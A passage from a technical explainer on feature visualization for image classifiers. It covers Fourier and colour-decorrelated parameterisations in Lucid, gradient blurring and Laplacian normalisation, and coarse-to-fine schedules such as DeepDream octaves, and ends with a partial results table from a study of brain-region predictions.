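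The sigmoid hardly changes these results at first. Its slope is 1/4 at mid-grey, where the image starts, so it shrinks all waves equally. Later, the slope is near zero for pixels close to black or white, so they respond little to further steps.

### What the Fourier basis does on its own

If there is no scaling (s = 1 at every frequency) and the transform is orthonormal, AAᵀ is the identity matrix. A plain gradient step then moves the image by ηg, as it would in pixel space.

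For example, if the gradient for a row of four pixels is 4, 0, 0, 0, its orthonormal Fourier coefficients are 2, 2, 2, 2. Adding these to the image's coefficients and transforming back changes the pixels by 4, 0, 0, 0, the same as adding the gradient to the pixels directly. The transform only rotates the axes, so it doesn't change the direction of steepest ascent.

If the code uses a transform that divides by the number of pixels instead, every wave's step shrinks by the same factor, which is 50,176 for a 224 × 224 image. A larger η can compensate for this, and the balance between coarse and fine waves doesn't change.

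Zhu and Cangelosi write the image as x = F⁻¹(z), with no frequency scale, and update z with a plain gradient step. In the algorithm as printed, the Fourier transform can neither remove noise nor change which solutions the search finds. They nevertheless state that this method "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts" and may alter the solutions found, and it is common to credit the Fourier basis itself with removing noise. Their algorithm also shifts, resizes or rotates the image at random before each of its 1,000 steps, and these transformations are a more likely reason for the clearer pictures. A run in pixel space with the same transformations and a matching step size would settle whether they are the cause.

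Even the unscaled transform changes Adam's steps, because Adam then evens out the movement of different waves instead of different pixels. This doesn't remove noise. The gradient in the previous section, whose strength falls as 1/√f, has half of its energy in the top half of the frequency range. Adam's first step in unscaled Fourier coefficients would move every wave equally and raise that share to three quarters, the same as in an image of random pixels. With the 1/f scale, the share falls to about a seventh.

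The useful combination is a scale that falls with frequency and an optimiser that gives each wave its own step size. The Fourier basis matters because it makes both easy to apply.

### Why 1/f is a natural choice

Olah and colleagues suggest, as a good first guess, a parameterisation whose coordinates are decorrelated and whitened for natural images. Coordinates are decorrelated when a straight-line fit on one doesn't help predict another, and whitened when they also have equal variance.

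Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 across many photographs, and that their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are the orthonormal Fourier transform of this two-pixel row. These are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing each by its standard deviation, 1.38 or 0.32, gives whitened coordinates. To get back to pixels, we multiply the whitened coordinates by the same standard deviations, which are the scale s, and then invert the Fourier transform.

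The matrix AAᵀ is then the covariance matrix of the pixels:

C = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

If the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, the step is proportional to 1 and 0.9. The second pixel changes even though its gradient is 0, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually change together. Gradients of 1 and 1 give a step proportional to 1.9 and 1.9, while gradients of 1 and −1 give only 0.1 and −0.1.

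For a full image one might expect to need the correlation between every pair of pixels. In a single colour channel of 224 × 224 pixels, there are more than a billion pairs. The Fourier transform avoids this as long as the correlation between two pixels depends only on their displacement and not on where in the image they are. Write c(d) for the covariance of two pixels that are d apart on a row of N pixels, and treat the row as a loop. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

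Σ_m c(n − m) · exp(2πi·km/N) = exp(2πi·kn/N) · Σ_d c(d) · exp(−2πi·kd/N)

The right-hand side is the same wave times a number that doesn't depend on the position n. Each wave is therefore an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the coefficients of waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated. The number is each coefficient's variance. If magnitudes in photographs fall as 1/f, these variances fall as 1/f² and the standard deviations as 1/f, which gives the Lucid scale with p = 1.

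Real photographs only approximately satisfy the assumptions. They don't wrap around at the borders, and the sky is more often at the top than at the bottom. *Feature Visualization* also overstates the case by describing the coefficients as independent. They are uncorrelated, but the waves in a photograph are still related because their phases align at edges. The scale can reproduce the typical strength of each wave, but it does not arrange the waves into edges and objects. Correlations between colours also remain and need a separate correction.

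The argument for whitening is also incomplete. A standard preconditioner compensates for the shape of the objective by taking shorter steps in directions where the slope changes quickly. Whitening instead uses the statistics of photographs, which are not guaranteed to match the shape of a particular unit's activation, so the case for it rests mostly on its results.

### Which direction is steepest

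We can also understand preconditioning in terms of steepest ascent. The steepest direction is the one that raises the activation most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. Olah and colleagues compare three measures.

Under the ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance, the best step d points along the gradient g. Under the L∞ distance, the length of a step is its largest change to any single pixel value. It then pays to change every value by the full amount allowed, which gives

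d = ε · sign(g)

This is the one-step adversarial attack from the previous section. Adam's first step in pixel space has the same form, though later steps resemble it less.

The decorrelated distance measures a step's length in whitened coordinates. If we write the step as d = Au and fix the length of u, the activation rises by about g·Au, which is largest when u points along Aᵀg. In pixels, the step therefore points along AAᵀg, which matches the step derived above.

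The two neighbouring pixels show how much the three can differ. Let the gradient be 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second:

| Distance | Direction of the step | Share of energy in the difference between the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 3, −1 | 80% |
| L∞ | 1, −1 | 100% |
| Decorrelated | 2.1, 1.7 | 1% |

A small enough step in any of these directions raises the activation, but the L∞ step changes only the contrast between neighbouring pixels, while the decorrelated step changes all pixels by almost the same amount.

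*Feature Visualization* shows the same tendency with the gradient of a real network. The decorrelated direction contains less high-frequency detail than the ordinary gradient, and the L∞ direction contains more. The sign function makes the weakest entries of the gradient as large as the strongest, so faint differences between neighbouring pixels become as prominent as large ones. By this reasoning, running Adam directly on pixels could add to the noise.

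### Earlier versions: blurring and normalising the gradient

Two older tricks have much the same effect without using Fourier coefficients. One, which *Feature Visualization* traces to Øygard in 2015, is to blur the gradient before adding it to the image.

The blur in the previous section multiplied a wave of length L by b = cos²(π/L). Blurring the gradient gives the update X ← X + ηbG for each wave, so b takes the place of s². Blurring the image instead of the gradient also shrinks the waves already in the image. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), a blog post with visualizations of several image classifiers, blurs the image and describes this as regularisation with a smoothness prior.

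The difference grows with the length of the run. Suppose that the gradient adds p to a wave's amplitude at every step, as before. After 2,000 steps the amplitudes are:

| | Repeats every 4 pixels | Repeats every 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No blurring | 2,000p | 2,000p |
| Blurring the gradient | 1,000p | about 1,980p |
| Blurring the image | p | about 100p |

Blurring the image limits how strong fine detail can become, while blurring the gradient only slows its growth. The detail can still reach any strength if the gradient keeps the same direction for long enough, so Olah and colleagues doubt that gradient blurring counts as regularisation. The only exception in this example is the wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. Its b is 0, so the blur acts as a true constraint by preventing the wave from growing at all.

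This light blur is also a very weak preconditioner. It slows the 4-pixel wave by a factor of 2 compared with the longest waves, whereas Lucid's scale slows it by a factor of 56², or 3,136, under plain ascent on a 224-pixel image. A wider blur has a stronger effect, but it cuts off fine waves much more abruptly than 1/f does.

Mordvintsev introduced the other trick, Laplacian pyramid gradient normalisation, in a 2016 notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which survives in a copy from izgzhen (2018). The notebook compares the method with a smoothness prior, which blurs the image to hold back the high frequencies until the low ones catch up. This takes many steps, and strengthening the low frequencies in the gradient is quicker.

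The procedure has four parts:

1. Blur the gradient and keep every second pixel in each direction, which gives a half-size version with only the coarser waves.
2. Enlarge the half-size version again and subtract it from the original. What remains is the finest band of detail.
3. Repeat on the half-size version until there are four bands of detail and one small, coarse remainder.
4. Divide each of the five by its own root-mean-square value, then enlarge and add them all back together.

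The blur in step 1 is the blur from the previous section applied twice, which gives it weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 along each axis.

Suppose the gradient looks like random noise. Each band covers about a doubling of frequency, so the finest band contains about three quarters of the energy, the next about three sixteenths, and so on. After the division, all the bands have about the same energy, as they do in a photograph with a 1/f spectrum. The normalised step therefore has roughly the same balance of frequencies as a natural image, whatever the balance in the gradient.

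The notebook applies the method to a channel in GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer at three image sizes in turn, and gets a smooth image with only 10 steps at each size. It presents this as an improvement over the same procedure without the normalisation, which produced images with mostly high frequencies, and again the only evidence is the images themselves.

Gradient blurring uses fixed weights, while Laplacian normalisation recalculates them from the gradient at every step. Olah and colleagues describe Laplacian normalisation as a kind of adaptive learning rate. Adam with scaled Fourier coefficients takes this idea further by adapting a separate rate for each coefficient instead of each band, and by using past gradients as well as the current one. According to the contribution notes in *Feature Visualization*, Mordvintsev found that normalising the frequencies in the gradient had a "radical effect",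 and Olah then reinterpreted this as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis.

Rescaling the gradient is still in use. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. At each step they took the Fourier transform of the latent's gradient, multiplied it by 1/f, and transformed it back. They compared images made with and without this filter for six channels. The filter gave a better image for four channels, a worse one for another, and no clear difference for the last. The worse image looked washed out and had lost some colour detail. They judged the images by eye and optimized latents rather than pixels, so the results are only modest support for using the method on classifiers.

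In their version, Adam updated the values of the latent after the filter had reshaped the gradient, so the reshaping survived. If Adam had been adjusting Fourier coefficients, multiplying their gradients by 1/f would have had almost no effect, because Adam would have divided the factor out, just as it cancels one of the two factors of s in the Fourier parameterisation. When Adam adjusts Fourier coefficients, the scale therefore has to be in the rule that builds the image.

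### Does it only speed up the search?

As long as no scale is zero, the matrix A is invertible and the parameterisation can produce the same images as before. The pixel gradient g is zero exactly when Aᵀg is zero, so preconditioning neither creates nor removes maxima. If an activation had a single maximum, gradient ascent would eventually reach it under either parameterisation, and preconditioning could only change how long it took.

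The activation of a deep unit can have many peaks, and the route the search takes then affects which one it reaches. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends at that peak, and preconditioning can move the borders between basins. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives a toy example in which two numbers, x and y, must each minimise (t² − 1)². This function is lowest at t = 1 and t = −1, so four pairs (x, y) are equally good solutions.

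Starting from x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, ordinary gradient descent updates x and y separately and ends at x = 1 and y = −1. We can instead write x = u + c and y = v + c, where c is shared, and adjust u, v and c. The slope is −1.5 for x and about 0.4 for y, so the steeper slope for x pushes c upward. As a result, the first step raises y by about 0.7η instead of lowering it by about 0.4η. After a few small steps y passes zero, and both numbers end at 1. The four solutions haven't changed, but the search reaches a different one. Correlated pixels link the movement of neighbours in a similar way.

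So preconditioning can select different solutions. Whether it does so in feature visualization is harder to establish, and Olah and colleagues leave the question open. They offer one observation on each side:

- Ordinary gradient descent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. This suggests that it hasn't converged and might reach equally good images with enough patience.
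- With all other regularisers turned off, the preconditioner still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns. This suggests that it leads to different solutions.

Neither observation is conclusive. An image can keep improving without approaching the same peak as another. And if the fine waves merely develop slowly, a run that stops after a fixed number of steps will still produce less fine detail. Olah and colleagues also found it hard to compare parameterisations fairly, because a step size that suits one may not suit another. Overall, they thought images in the decorrelated space looked much better and developed faster.

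Running each version close to convergence would be a better test. Reinbold and Westermann (2020) nearly did this in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, though their aim was to recover the mixture of channels that a finished visualization had been optimised for. They looked for the mixture whose gradient at that image was closest to zero, which works only if the image is near a maximum. On GoogLeNet they therefore ran 3,000 steps of Adam followed by 500 of L-BFGS, a slower method that also estimates how the slope changes.

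They tried pixels, unscaled Fourier coefficients and coefficients with a frequency scale, on GoogLeNet and on a small DenseNet, another convolutional classifier. Image quality "change[d] notably", but they recovered the mixtures equally well with all three. If all three had come close to a maximum, the maxima must have been different, which favours selection.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Reinbold and Westermann measured the gradient with respect to the parameters, so any gradient left in the fine waves counted for less in the scaled version. Those images could have been further from a maximum in pixel space than they appeared. Different random starts can also lead to different maxima within a single parameterisation. A convincing test would need to use the same starting images throughout and measure fine detail numerically.

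*Feature Accentuation* compared pixels with scaled Fourier coefficients on GoogLeNet and found that the pixel version tended to produce adversarial noise. It used the Fourier version for its remaining experiments. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports a benefit on style transfer, which optimises an image to combine the content of one picture with the style of another. Most earlier attempts had worked well only with VGG networks. Switching from pixels to scaled Fourier coefficients gave good results with a different network, though the implementation also used random transformations.

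But if the preconditioner mainly slows the growth of fine detail, how well it suppresses that detail depends on when the run stops. On a 224-pixel image, Lucid's scale gives the longest wave 56 times the scale of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels. If both have steady gradients, Adam needs 2,560 steps, the full standard run, to make the short wave as strong as the long wave is after 46 steps. By then the short wave alone is strong enough to swing a grey pixel between roughly a third and two thirds of full brightness. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) found that on deeper networks the high frequencies eventually appear, and that the finished images have far more high-frequency energy than photographs.

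## Decorrelated colour

The Fourier parameterisation treats a colour image as three separate greyscale images, one each for red, green and blue. It reduces correlations between positions within each image, but the red, green and blue values at any one position still tend to rise and fall together. The standard method therefore adds a second change of coordinates, for colour.

The correlation between colour channels comes largely from lighting. *Dimensionality reduction for image and texture set compression* (2020) explains that the light on a surface scales all of its colour channels, whatever the surface's colour. For example, an orange wall that reflects 80% of red light, 50% of green and 30% of blue has pixel values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 in full white light, and 0.16, 0.10 and 0.06 in a shadow with a fifth of the light. Photographs contain many such changes in lighting, so a pixel with a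 high red value usually has high green and blue values too.

A spatial Fourier transform is linear and works on one channel at a time, so it can't remove this relation. If the red values along a row are 7, 3, 3, 3, their Fourier coefficients are 16, 4, 4, 4. If green is half as strong everywhere, its coefficients are 8, 2, 2, 2. Each is half the corresponding red coefficient, so the red coefficient predicts the green one as well as the red pixel predicted the green pixel.

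### Measuring and factoring the colour covariance

The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to measure how colours vary together in the training images. Treat every pixel as a column c of three numbers, and let μ be the average colour. The covariance matrix is

Σ = average of (c − μ)(c − μ)ᵀ

This is a 3 × 3 table with the variance of each channel on the diagonal and the covariances between channels elsewhere. The next step is to find a matrix L with

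Σ = LLᵀ

The optimiser then adjusts three coordinates u, and the program sets the colour to Lu. This is the whitening construction from the previous section, applied to colour channels instead of neighbouring pixels.

Lucid's setting for this step is named `decorrelate`, which can confuse readers because multiplying by L introduces correlation between colour channels. Only the coordinates that the optimiser adjusts are decorrelated.

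### The matrix in the Lucid code

Lucid doesn't measure Σ afresh for each run. It contains a fixed matrix, which ryanholbrook copies with the comment that it comes from ImageNet statistics. The last two rows of this table follow from the nine numbers above them:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
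| Length of column | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Share of colour variance | 91% | 7% | 2% |

Raising coordinate 1 raises all three channels almost equally, so it roughly controls brightness. Raising coordinate 2 raises red and lowers blue, which moves a grey pixel towards orange, while lowering it moves the pixel towards blue. Coordinate 3 shifts the pixel along the axis between magenta and green. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose gives the covariance. The correlations computed from it are 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue.

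Reinhard, Ashikhmin, Gooch and Shirley had arrived at a similar division in 2001, with one axis for brightness and two for colour contrasts, for transferring colours between photographs. According to *Logarithmic Color Spaces, PCA, and the lαβ Intuition* (2025), they took logarithms of the channels, which turns the scaling effect of light into addition, and then rotated the axes to decorrelate them.

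Before using the matrix, the code divides every entry by 0.46, the length of the longest column. This changes the overall size of the steps but not the balance between colours, so the examples below mostly ignore it. The division puzzled the participants in *How to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, a question-and-answer thread about the Lucid code.

### One gradient step with and without the matrix

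A single wave, such as one cycle across the image, has a coefficient in each colour channel. Suppose the gradient g for those three coefficients is 3 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue, so the unit's activation increases with more red and less green and blue. In ordinary RGB coordinates, a plain gradient step makes those changes.

With Lucid's matrix M, the gradient for the coordinates is Mᵀg, or 0.24, 0.36 and 0.08. Multiplying by M again converts the step back to colours:

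MMᵀg = Σg ≈ (0.096, 0.061, 0.035)

Green and blue now also rise, but less than red. A small enough step still increases the activation, because the gain from red outweighs the loss from green and blue. Where the wave is positive, the step makes the image brighter and slightly orange instead of pure red.

Adam moves every coordinate by about the same amount, so if the directions of movement in red, green and blue are unrelated, only a third of the energy in an RGB step goes into brightness. The other two thirds goes into colour contrasts, producing the colour equivalent of pixel noise. With Lucid's matrix, 91% of the energy goes into brightness, the same share as in the photographs used to derive the matrix.

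### Two different square roots

*Feature Visualization* names a Cholesky decomposition as the way to factor Σ. This gives an L whose entries above the diagonal are all zero. Lucid's matrix has no such zeros, and its name in the code, `color_correlation_svd_sqrt`, points to a singular value decomposition (SVD). The person who started the thread noticed the mismatch. An answer there gives the formula for the SVD version. For a covariance matrix, the decomposition is Σ = USUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and S holds the variance along each. The factor is then

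M = U√S

The participant who asked the question also measured the covariance directly and reported that the stored matrix reproduced it up to a constant factor.

Both factors are legitimate. Thoma gives the general condition: any matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ turns colours into whitened coordinates, and the inverse of either factor satisfies it. To see how the two are related, let Q = L⁻¹M. Then

QQᵀ = L⁻¹MMᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I

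So M = LQ, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Factoring the covariance from Lucid's matrix by the Cholesky method gives

L ≈ [0.28, 0, 0; 0.25, 0.11, 0; 0.23, 0.13, 0.12]

Here the first coordinate changes all three channels, the second changes green and blue, and the third changes only blue. This pattern depends on listing red first. R Documentation's *whiten* page, which describes a statistics function with several whitening methods, warns that the Cholesky method depends on the order of the variables.

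Plain gradient ascent gives the same image with either factor, because the step in colour is LLᵀg or MMᵀg, and both equal Σg. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so for Adam the choice of axes matters. This table gives the first step for the gradient 3, −1, −1, scaled so that the change in red is 1:

| Optimiser and coordinates | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, RGB | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
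| Plain ascent, either factor | 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Adam, RGB | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Adam, Lucid's SVD factor | 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Adam, Cholesky factor | 1 | 0.50 | −0.07 |

Adam's step is pale red with Lucid's matrix and closer to orange with the Cholesky factor. This difference should partly average out over many waves, because if the signs of the coordinates' gradients are random and independent, Adam's steps have covariance proportional to Σ with either factor.

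The lengths of the colour matrix's columns matter as well as their directions. *Feature visualisation* (2018), a blog tutorial, gives a formula that converts coordinates to RGB with a matrix P of principal directions, without multiplying them by their standard deviations. Such a matrix satisfies PPᵀ = I, so it has no effect under plain gradient ascent, just like a Fourier transform without a frequency scale.

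### The sigmoid at the end

After mixing the colours, Lucid passes each channel's value t through the sigmoid, which keeps the pixel x between 0 and 1. A value of 0 becomes mid-grey, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. For very dark pixels, x is close to e^t, so adding the same amount to all three channels multiplies them by the same factor, as a stronger light would.

During backpropagation, the gradient for the sigmoid's input t is the gradient for the pixel value x times x(1 − x). This factor is 0.25 at mid-grey and 0.0066 at t = 5, where the pixel has reached 0.993. Darkening such a saturated pixel might raise the activation a lot, but the pixel contributes only about a thirty-eighth as much to the gradient as a mid-grey pixel with the same pixel gradient. The pixel can still leave saturation, because each Fourier coefficient affects the whole image and gradients from less extreme pixels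 can change a coefficient in a way that also makes the saturated pixel less extreme.

The sigmoid also washes out colour in bright areas. It maps red, green and blue values of 1, 0 and −1 to 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which is an orange-brown pixel. Adding 4 to each input gives 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, which is nearly white. Red and blue differ by 2 before the sigmoid in both cases, but their difference in the pixel drops from 0.46 to 0.04.

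The match with photographs is only approximate because Σ describes finished pixel values, while Lucid imposes it on the values before the sigmoid. Near mid-grey, the balance of colours is unaffected because the sigmoid shrinks every channel by the same factor of 4. Further from mid-grey, the factor differs between channels, which changes the balance.

### What the comparisons show

*Feature Visualization* shows the direction of steepest ascent before and after decorrelating the colours. This comparison isolates the effect of decorrelation, but it shows a single direction rather than a finished image, and the article does not measure the difference.

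Lucid's tutorial optimises unit 2 of mixed4a in a 128-pixel image, once with plain pixels and RGB colours, and once with Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colour. After 512 steps the objective is 809 in the first run and 1,191 in the second, which is 47% higher. Each setup is run only once, and because the tutorial changes both settings together, the colour step might account for much of the gain or none of it. A higher activation also doesn't guarantee a clearer picture.

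*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* includes a more systematic ablation study, but it doesn't test colour decorrelation. The study removes random crops, added noise and a transparency mask one at a time and scores the resulting images.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) also relied on visual judgement in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used a classifier's activations to predict brain responses in fMRI scans, then optimised images to raise the predicted responses. For images aimed at single voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures, they decorrelated the colours and started from a nearly black image instead of a grey one. They found the images easier to interpret, but because they made both changes at once, the effect of decorrelation alone is unclear.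 They left testing the effect on real brain responses for future work.

Their other images, aimed at whole brain regions, used neither change. When people viewed these in a scanner, the images made for a region usually activated it more than images made for other regions did. This suggests that decorrelated colour is not essential for making images that activate their target region, though it may still make them easier to read.

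Many users never make the comparison because Lucent's image function decorrelates colours by default. Researchers still use the library; *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, used it to visualize directions in activation space that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". Testing the colour step alone would take little effort. Pairs of runs could share the same random starts and Fourier scale and differ only in this setting, with a measure of how much of each finished image's variation is in colour.

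### What an average colour matrix leaves out

Σ summarises the colours of a single dataset. The 2018 blog tutorial computes its directions from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, while Lucid's matrix comes from ImageNet. Either may be poorly suited to a network trained on satellite images or stained tissue, where colours vary differently. Even within ImageNet, the matrix averages over forests, kitchens and sunsets. Lucid also uses the same matrix at every spatial frequency, which assumes that colours are related in the same way in broad shapes and fine texture.

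Like the frequency scale, the colour matrix is invertible, so it doesn't constrain the final image. The image can still end up with colours that no photograph contains if the gradient keeps moving it towards them.

Unusual colours take longer to reach. Suppose a unit responds best to a uniform vivid green, with pixel values of 0.12, 0.88 and 0.12. In RGB coordinates, each channel's value before the sigmoid has to move by 2. With Lucid's matrix, including the division by 0.46, the magenta–green coordinate has to reach about −25 because its column in the matrix is so short. A near-white image, at 0.88 in every channel, requires a brightness coordinate of only 3.5. With a steady gradient and Adam's usual step size of 0.05, Lucid's code would take about 280 steps to turn the whole image near-white and about 2,000 to turn it green, out of a standard run of 2,560. Without colour decorrelation,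 either would take about 160 steps.

The frequency scale and the colour matrix both slow the search for fine colour detail. In a 224-pixel image, a magenta–green wave that repeats every 4 pixels has about 1/420 of the scale of the longest brightness wave. If a unit detects a fine pattern of magenta and green, a run that stops early may show the pattern's shapes in nearly grey tones. A small green patch could form sooner, because many waves can add up in one place.

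## Low-frequency curricula: coarse structure before detail

The frequency scale holds fine detail back by the same factor at every step. A low-frequency curriculum instead changes the restriction during the run, allowing only broad shapes at first and finer detail once those shapes have had time to settle.

A fixed frequency scale and a permanent penalty such as total variation also favour coarse structure. The scale lets fine waves grow from the first step, but more slowly than coarse ones. The penalty still applies at the end, so the finished image is a compromise between activating the unit and reducing the penalty. A curriculum that ends by lifting its restriction completely finishes on the plain objective, with its maxima unchanged, so it can affect only which maximum the search approaches.

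### DeepDream's repeated enlargement

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, showed photographs of clouds that the DeepDream method had filled with animals. They released code for it two weeks later, with the post *DeepDream* (2015). The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, works through a photograph at four sizes, which it calls octaves. Its example is a picture of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide:

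1. Shrink the photograph three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time. This gives widths of about 731, 522 and 373 pixels.
2. Run 10 steps of gradient ascent on the smallest version.
3. Subtract the shrunken photograph from the result. What remains is the detail that the optimisation added.
4. Enlarge this added detail by 1.4, add it to the next larger version of the photograph, and run another 10 steps.
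5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to full size.

Enlarging only the added detail keeps the photograph sharp. The code also keeps the steps small by rescaling each gradient so that one step changes the pixel values by 1.5 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. Ten steps can therefore change them by at most 15 on average.

Anything drawn at the smallest size grows by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, by the end, so its shortest possible wave is about 5.5 pixels long in the finished picture, and finer waves have to come from the later sizes. Working at several sizes also produces large dogs' heads with smaller ones inside and around them, because GoogLeNet's filters cover a fixed number of pixels. A head that excites a unit when it is 100 pixels wide takes up 27% of the picture's width at the first size and 10% at the last.

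### A blur that weakens

Audun Øygard used a different schedule for pictures of whole classes. In *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), Øygard mixed two classes in one image, such as a gorilla and a French horn. The accompanying notebook, *deepdraw mixing classes*, starts from almost white noise, 350 pixels wide. At each step it picks a random crop of 224 × 224 pixels near the place where the object should appear, raises the score of the class, and blurs the crop. The blur gets narrower as the run goes on:

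| Stage | Steps | Width of the blur, in pixels | Score to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 2.5 falling to 0.78 | Final classifier |
| 2, after enlarging by 1.2 | 150 | 0.94 falling to 0.78 | Final classifier |
| 3, after enlarging by 1.2 again | 150 | 0.94 falling to 0.44 | Later side classifier |
| 4 | 10 | 0.44 falling to 0.30 | Earlier side classifier |

The width is the standard deviation of a Gaussian blur. It goes back up at the start of stages 2 and 3 because the picture has just become larger, and 0.94 is 0.78 times 1.2. The side classifiers are extra outputs that GoogLeNet's designers added partway through the network to help with training. The last two stages use them, so the objective also moves towards the earlier layers, which respond to simpler and more local patterns.

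Blurring the image acts as a penalty, as explained earlier: if the gradient adds p to a wave at every step, the wave's amplitude settles at p · b/(1 − b), where b is the fraction that survives one blur. Narrowing the blur raises this ceiling:

| Width of the blur | Wave that repeats every 4 pixels | Wave that repeats every 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.0004p | 8p |
| 0.78 | 0.9p | 85p |
| 0.44 | 6.6p | 390p |

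At the start, the fine wave is practically absent. By the end of stage 3, its maximum amplitude is about 15,000 times higher than at the start, while the coarse wave's maximum is about 50 times higher. Some blur remains throughout, but it barely softens the image in the last 10 steps.

*Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with blurring the gradient, but this notebook and Øygard's later post, *Peeking inside Convnets*, blur the image. The restriction on high frequencies is therefore a penalty that weakens. Szokalski and Modrzejewski, who cite Øygard for the idea, do blur the gradient, and they reduce the blur over the run.

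### Staged resolution and widening masks

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried a three-stage schedule with resolutions of 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 256 × 256. In their main, unstaged setup, the optimiser adjusts a 64 × 64 grid of Fourier coefficients, and the program sets all higher frequencies to zero before converting the grid to a 256-pixel image. Unlike in DeepDream, the network always receives an image of the same size, so a pattern stays the same size relative to the filters.

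The same idea fits into the Fourier parameterisation as a mask that widens:

x = F⁻¹(m_t ⊙ s ⊙ z)

Here m_t is 1 for frequencies up to a cut-off and 0 above it, and the cut-off rises with the step number t. On a 256-pixel image, grids of 64, 128 and 256 correspond to cut-offs of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 cycle per pixel along each axis. The shortest wave along an axis is 8, 4 or 2 pixels long, and the optimiser controls a sixteenth, a quarter or all of the waves. The cut-off can also rise a little at every step. Letting m_t fall gradually from 1 to 0 as frequency increases reduces the faint ripples that a sharp cut-off leaves beside edges.

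Masking frequencies can make Adam take oversized steps when the mask widens. While a coefficient is masked, its gradient is zero, so Adam's two running averages for it stay at zero. Adam normally corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction depends on the number of steps since the start of the run and is negligible by the time the mask widens. With Adam's usual settings and a steady gradient, a newly admitted wave would move about three times the normal distance in its first step and more than six times in its tenth. Fine detail would then appear abruptly, when the schedule should introduce it gradually. Restarting Adam at each stage avoids the problem.

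### Why the order can matter

Like preconditioning, a schedule can change the result of a long optimization only if the activation has many maxima. In that case, the early steps can set the layout that later detail has to fit.

Let c be the strength of a coarse wave, whose sign decides whether the left or the right of the image is light, and f the strength of a fine wave. Suppose the activation is

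a(c, f) = 2c² + 0.6c − c⁴ − 0.2c³ − (f − c)²

The last term means the detail has to match the layout. The activation has two maxima, 1.4 at c = f = 1 and 0.6 at c = f = −1.

Suppose a run starts with no layout, c = 0, and some fine noise, f = −1. The slope for c is 0.6 + 2f = −1.4, so c falls. If both numbers change together in small steps, they end at the worse maximum, so the starting noise has determined the layout. If f is instead held at 0 for the first part of the run, the slope for c starts at +0.6, and c climbs to about 0.76. When f is then allowed to change, it rises too, and both end at 1.

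A fixed frequency scale can give the same result here without a schedule. In Lucid's parameterisation, the starting noise is much fainter at high frequencies, and if f starts at −0.03 instead of −1, the slope for c is positive from the beginning. The two methods differ more when the gradient keeps pushing towards fine detail, because a scale only slows the growth of that detail while a mask blocks it.

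DeepDream offers some informal evidence that the structure already in an image influences what optimisation adds. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, that rocks and trees turned into buildings, and that birds and insects appeared among leaves. The effect may be weaker when optimising for a single unit, because DeepDream's objective exaggerates whatever is already there. The notebook also runs the procedure 100 times on its own output, zooming in by 5% each time. After a while the original photograph no longer matters and some patterns keep coming back, which the notebook describes as "suggestive of basins of attraction".

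### A test on a model of brain responses

Bladon and Bent made the only measured comparison of a staged run with an unstaged one, and they used TRIBE v2 instead of a classifier. TRIBE v2 predicts the activity an fMRI scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. It takes its input from V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer transformer trained on video. They left both networks unchanged and optimised still images, repeated as the frames of a video, to raise the predicted response of one brain region at a time.

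Their objective was the average response in the target region minus the average response everywhere else, with a small penalty on the total energy of the Fourier coefficients. They subtracted the other regions because simply maximising the target tended to raise many regions at once. The main experiment used greyscale images, the 64 × 64 grid and 3,000 steps, with five random starts for each of seven regions. This table gives the best start for each:

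| Region | Known to respond to | Predicted response | Rise over random noise | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges | 0.155 | 0.179 | Dense small edges and swirls |
| V2 | Contours, textures | 0.138 | 0.143 | Much the same, with more junctions |
| V3 | Contours, textures | 0.179 | 0.183 | Larger patterns |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes | 0.292 | 0.248 | Curves two to three times V1's scale |
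| MT | Motion | 0.490 | 0.700 | Radial or diagonal streaks |
| FFA | Faces | 0.339 | 0.359 | Eyes, noses, mouths |
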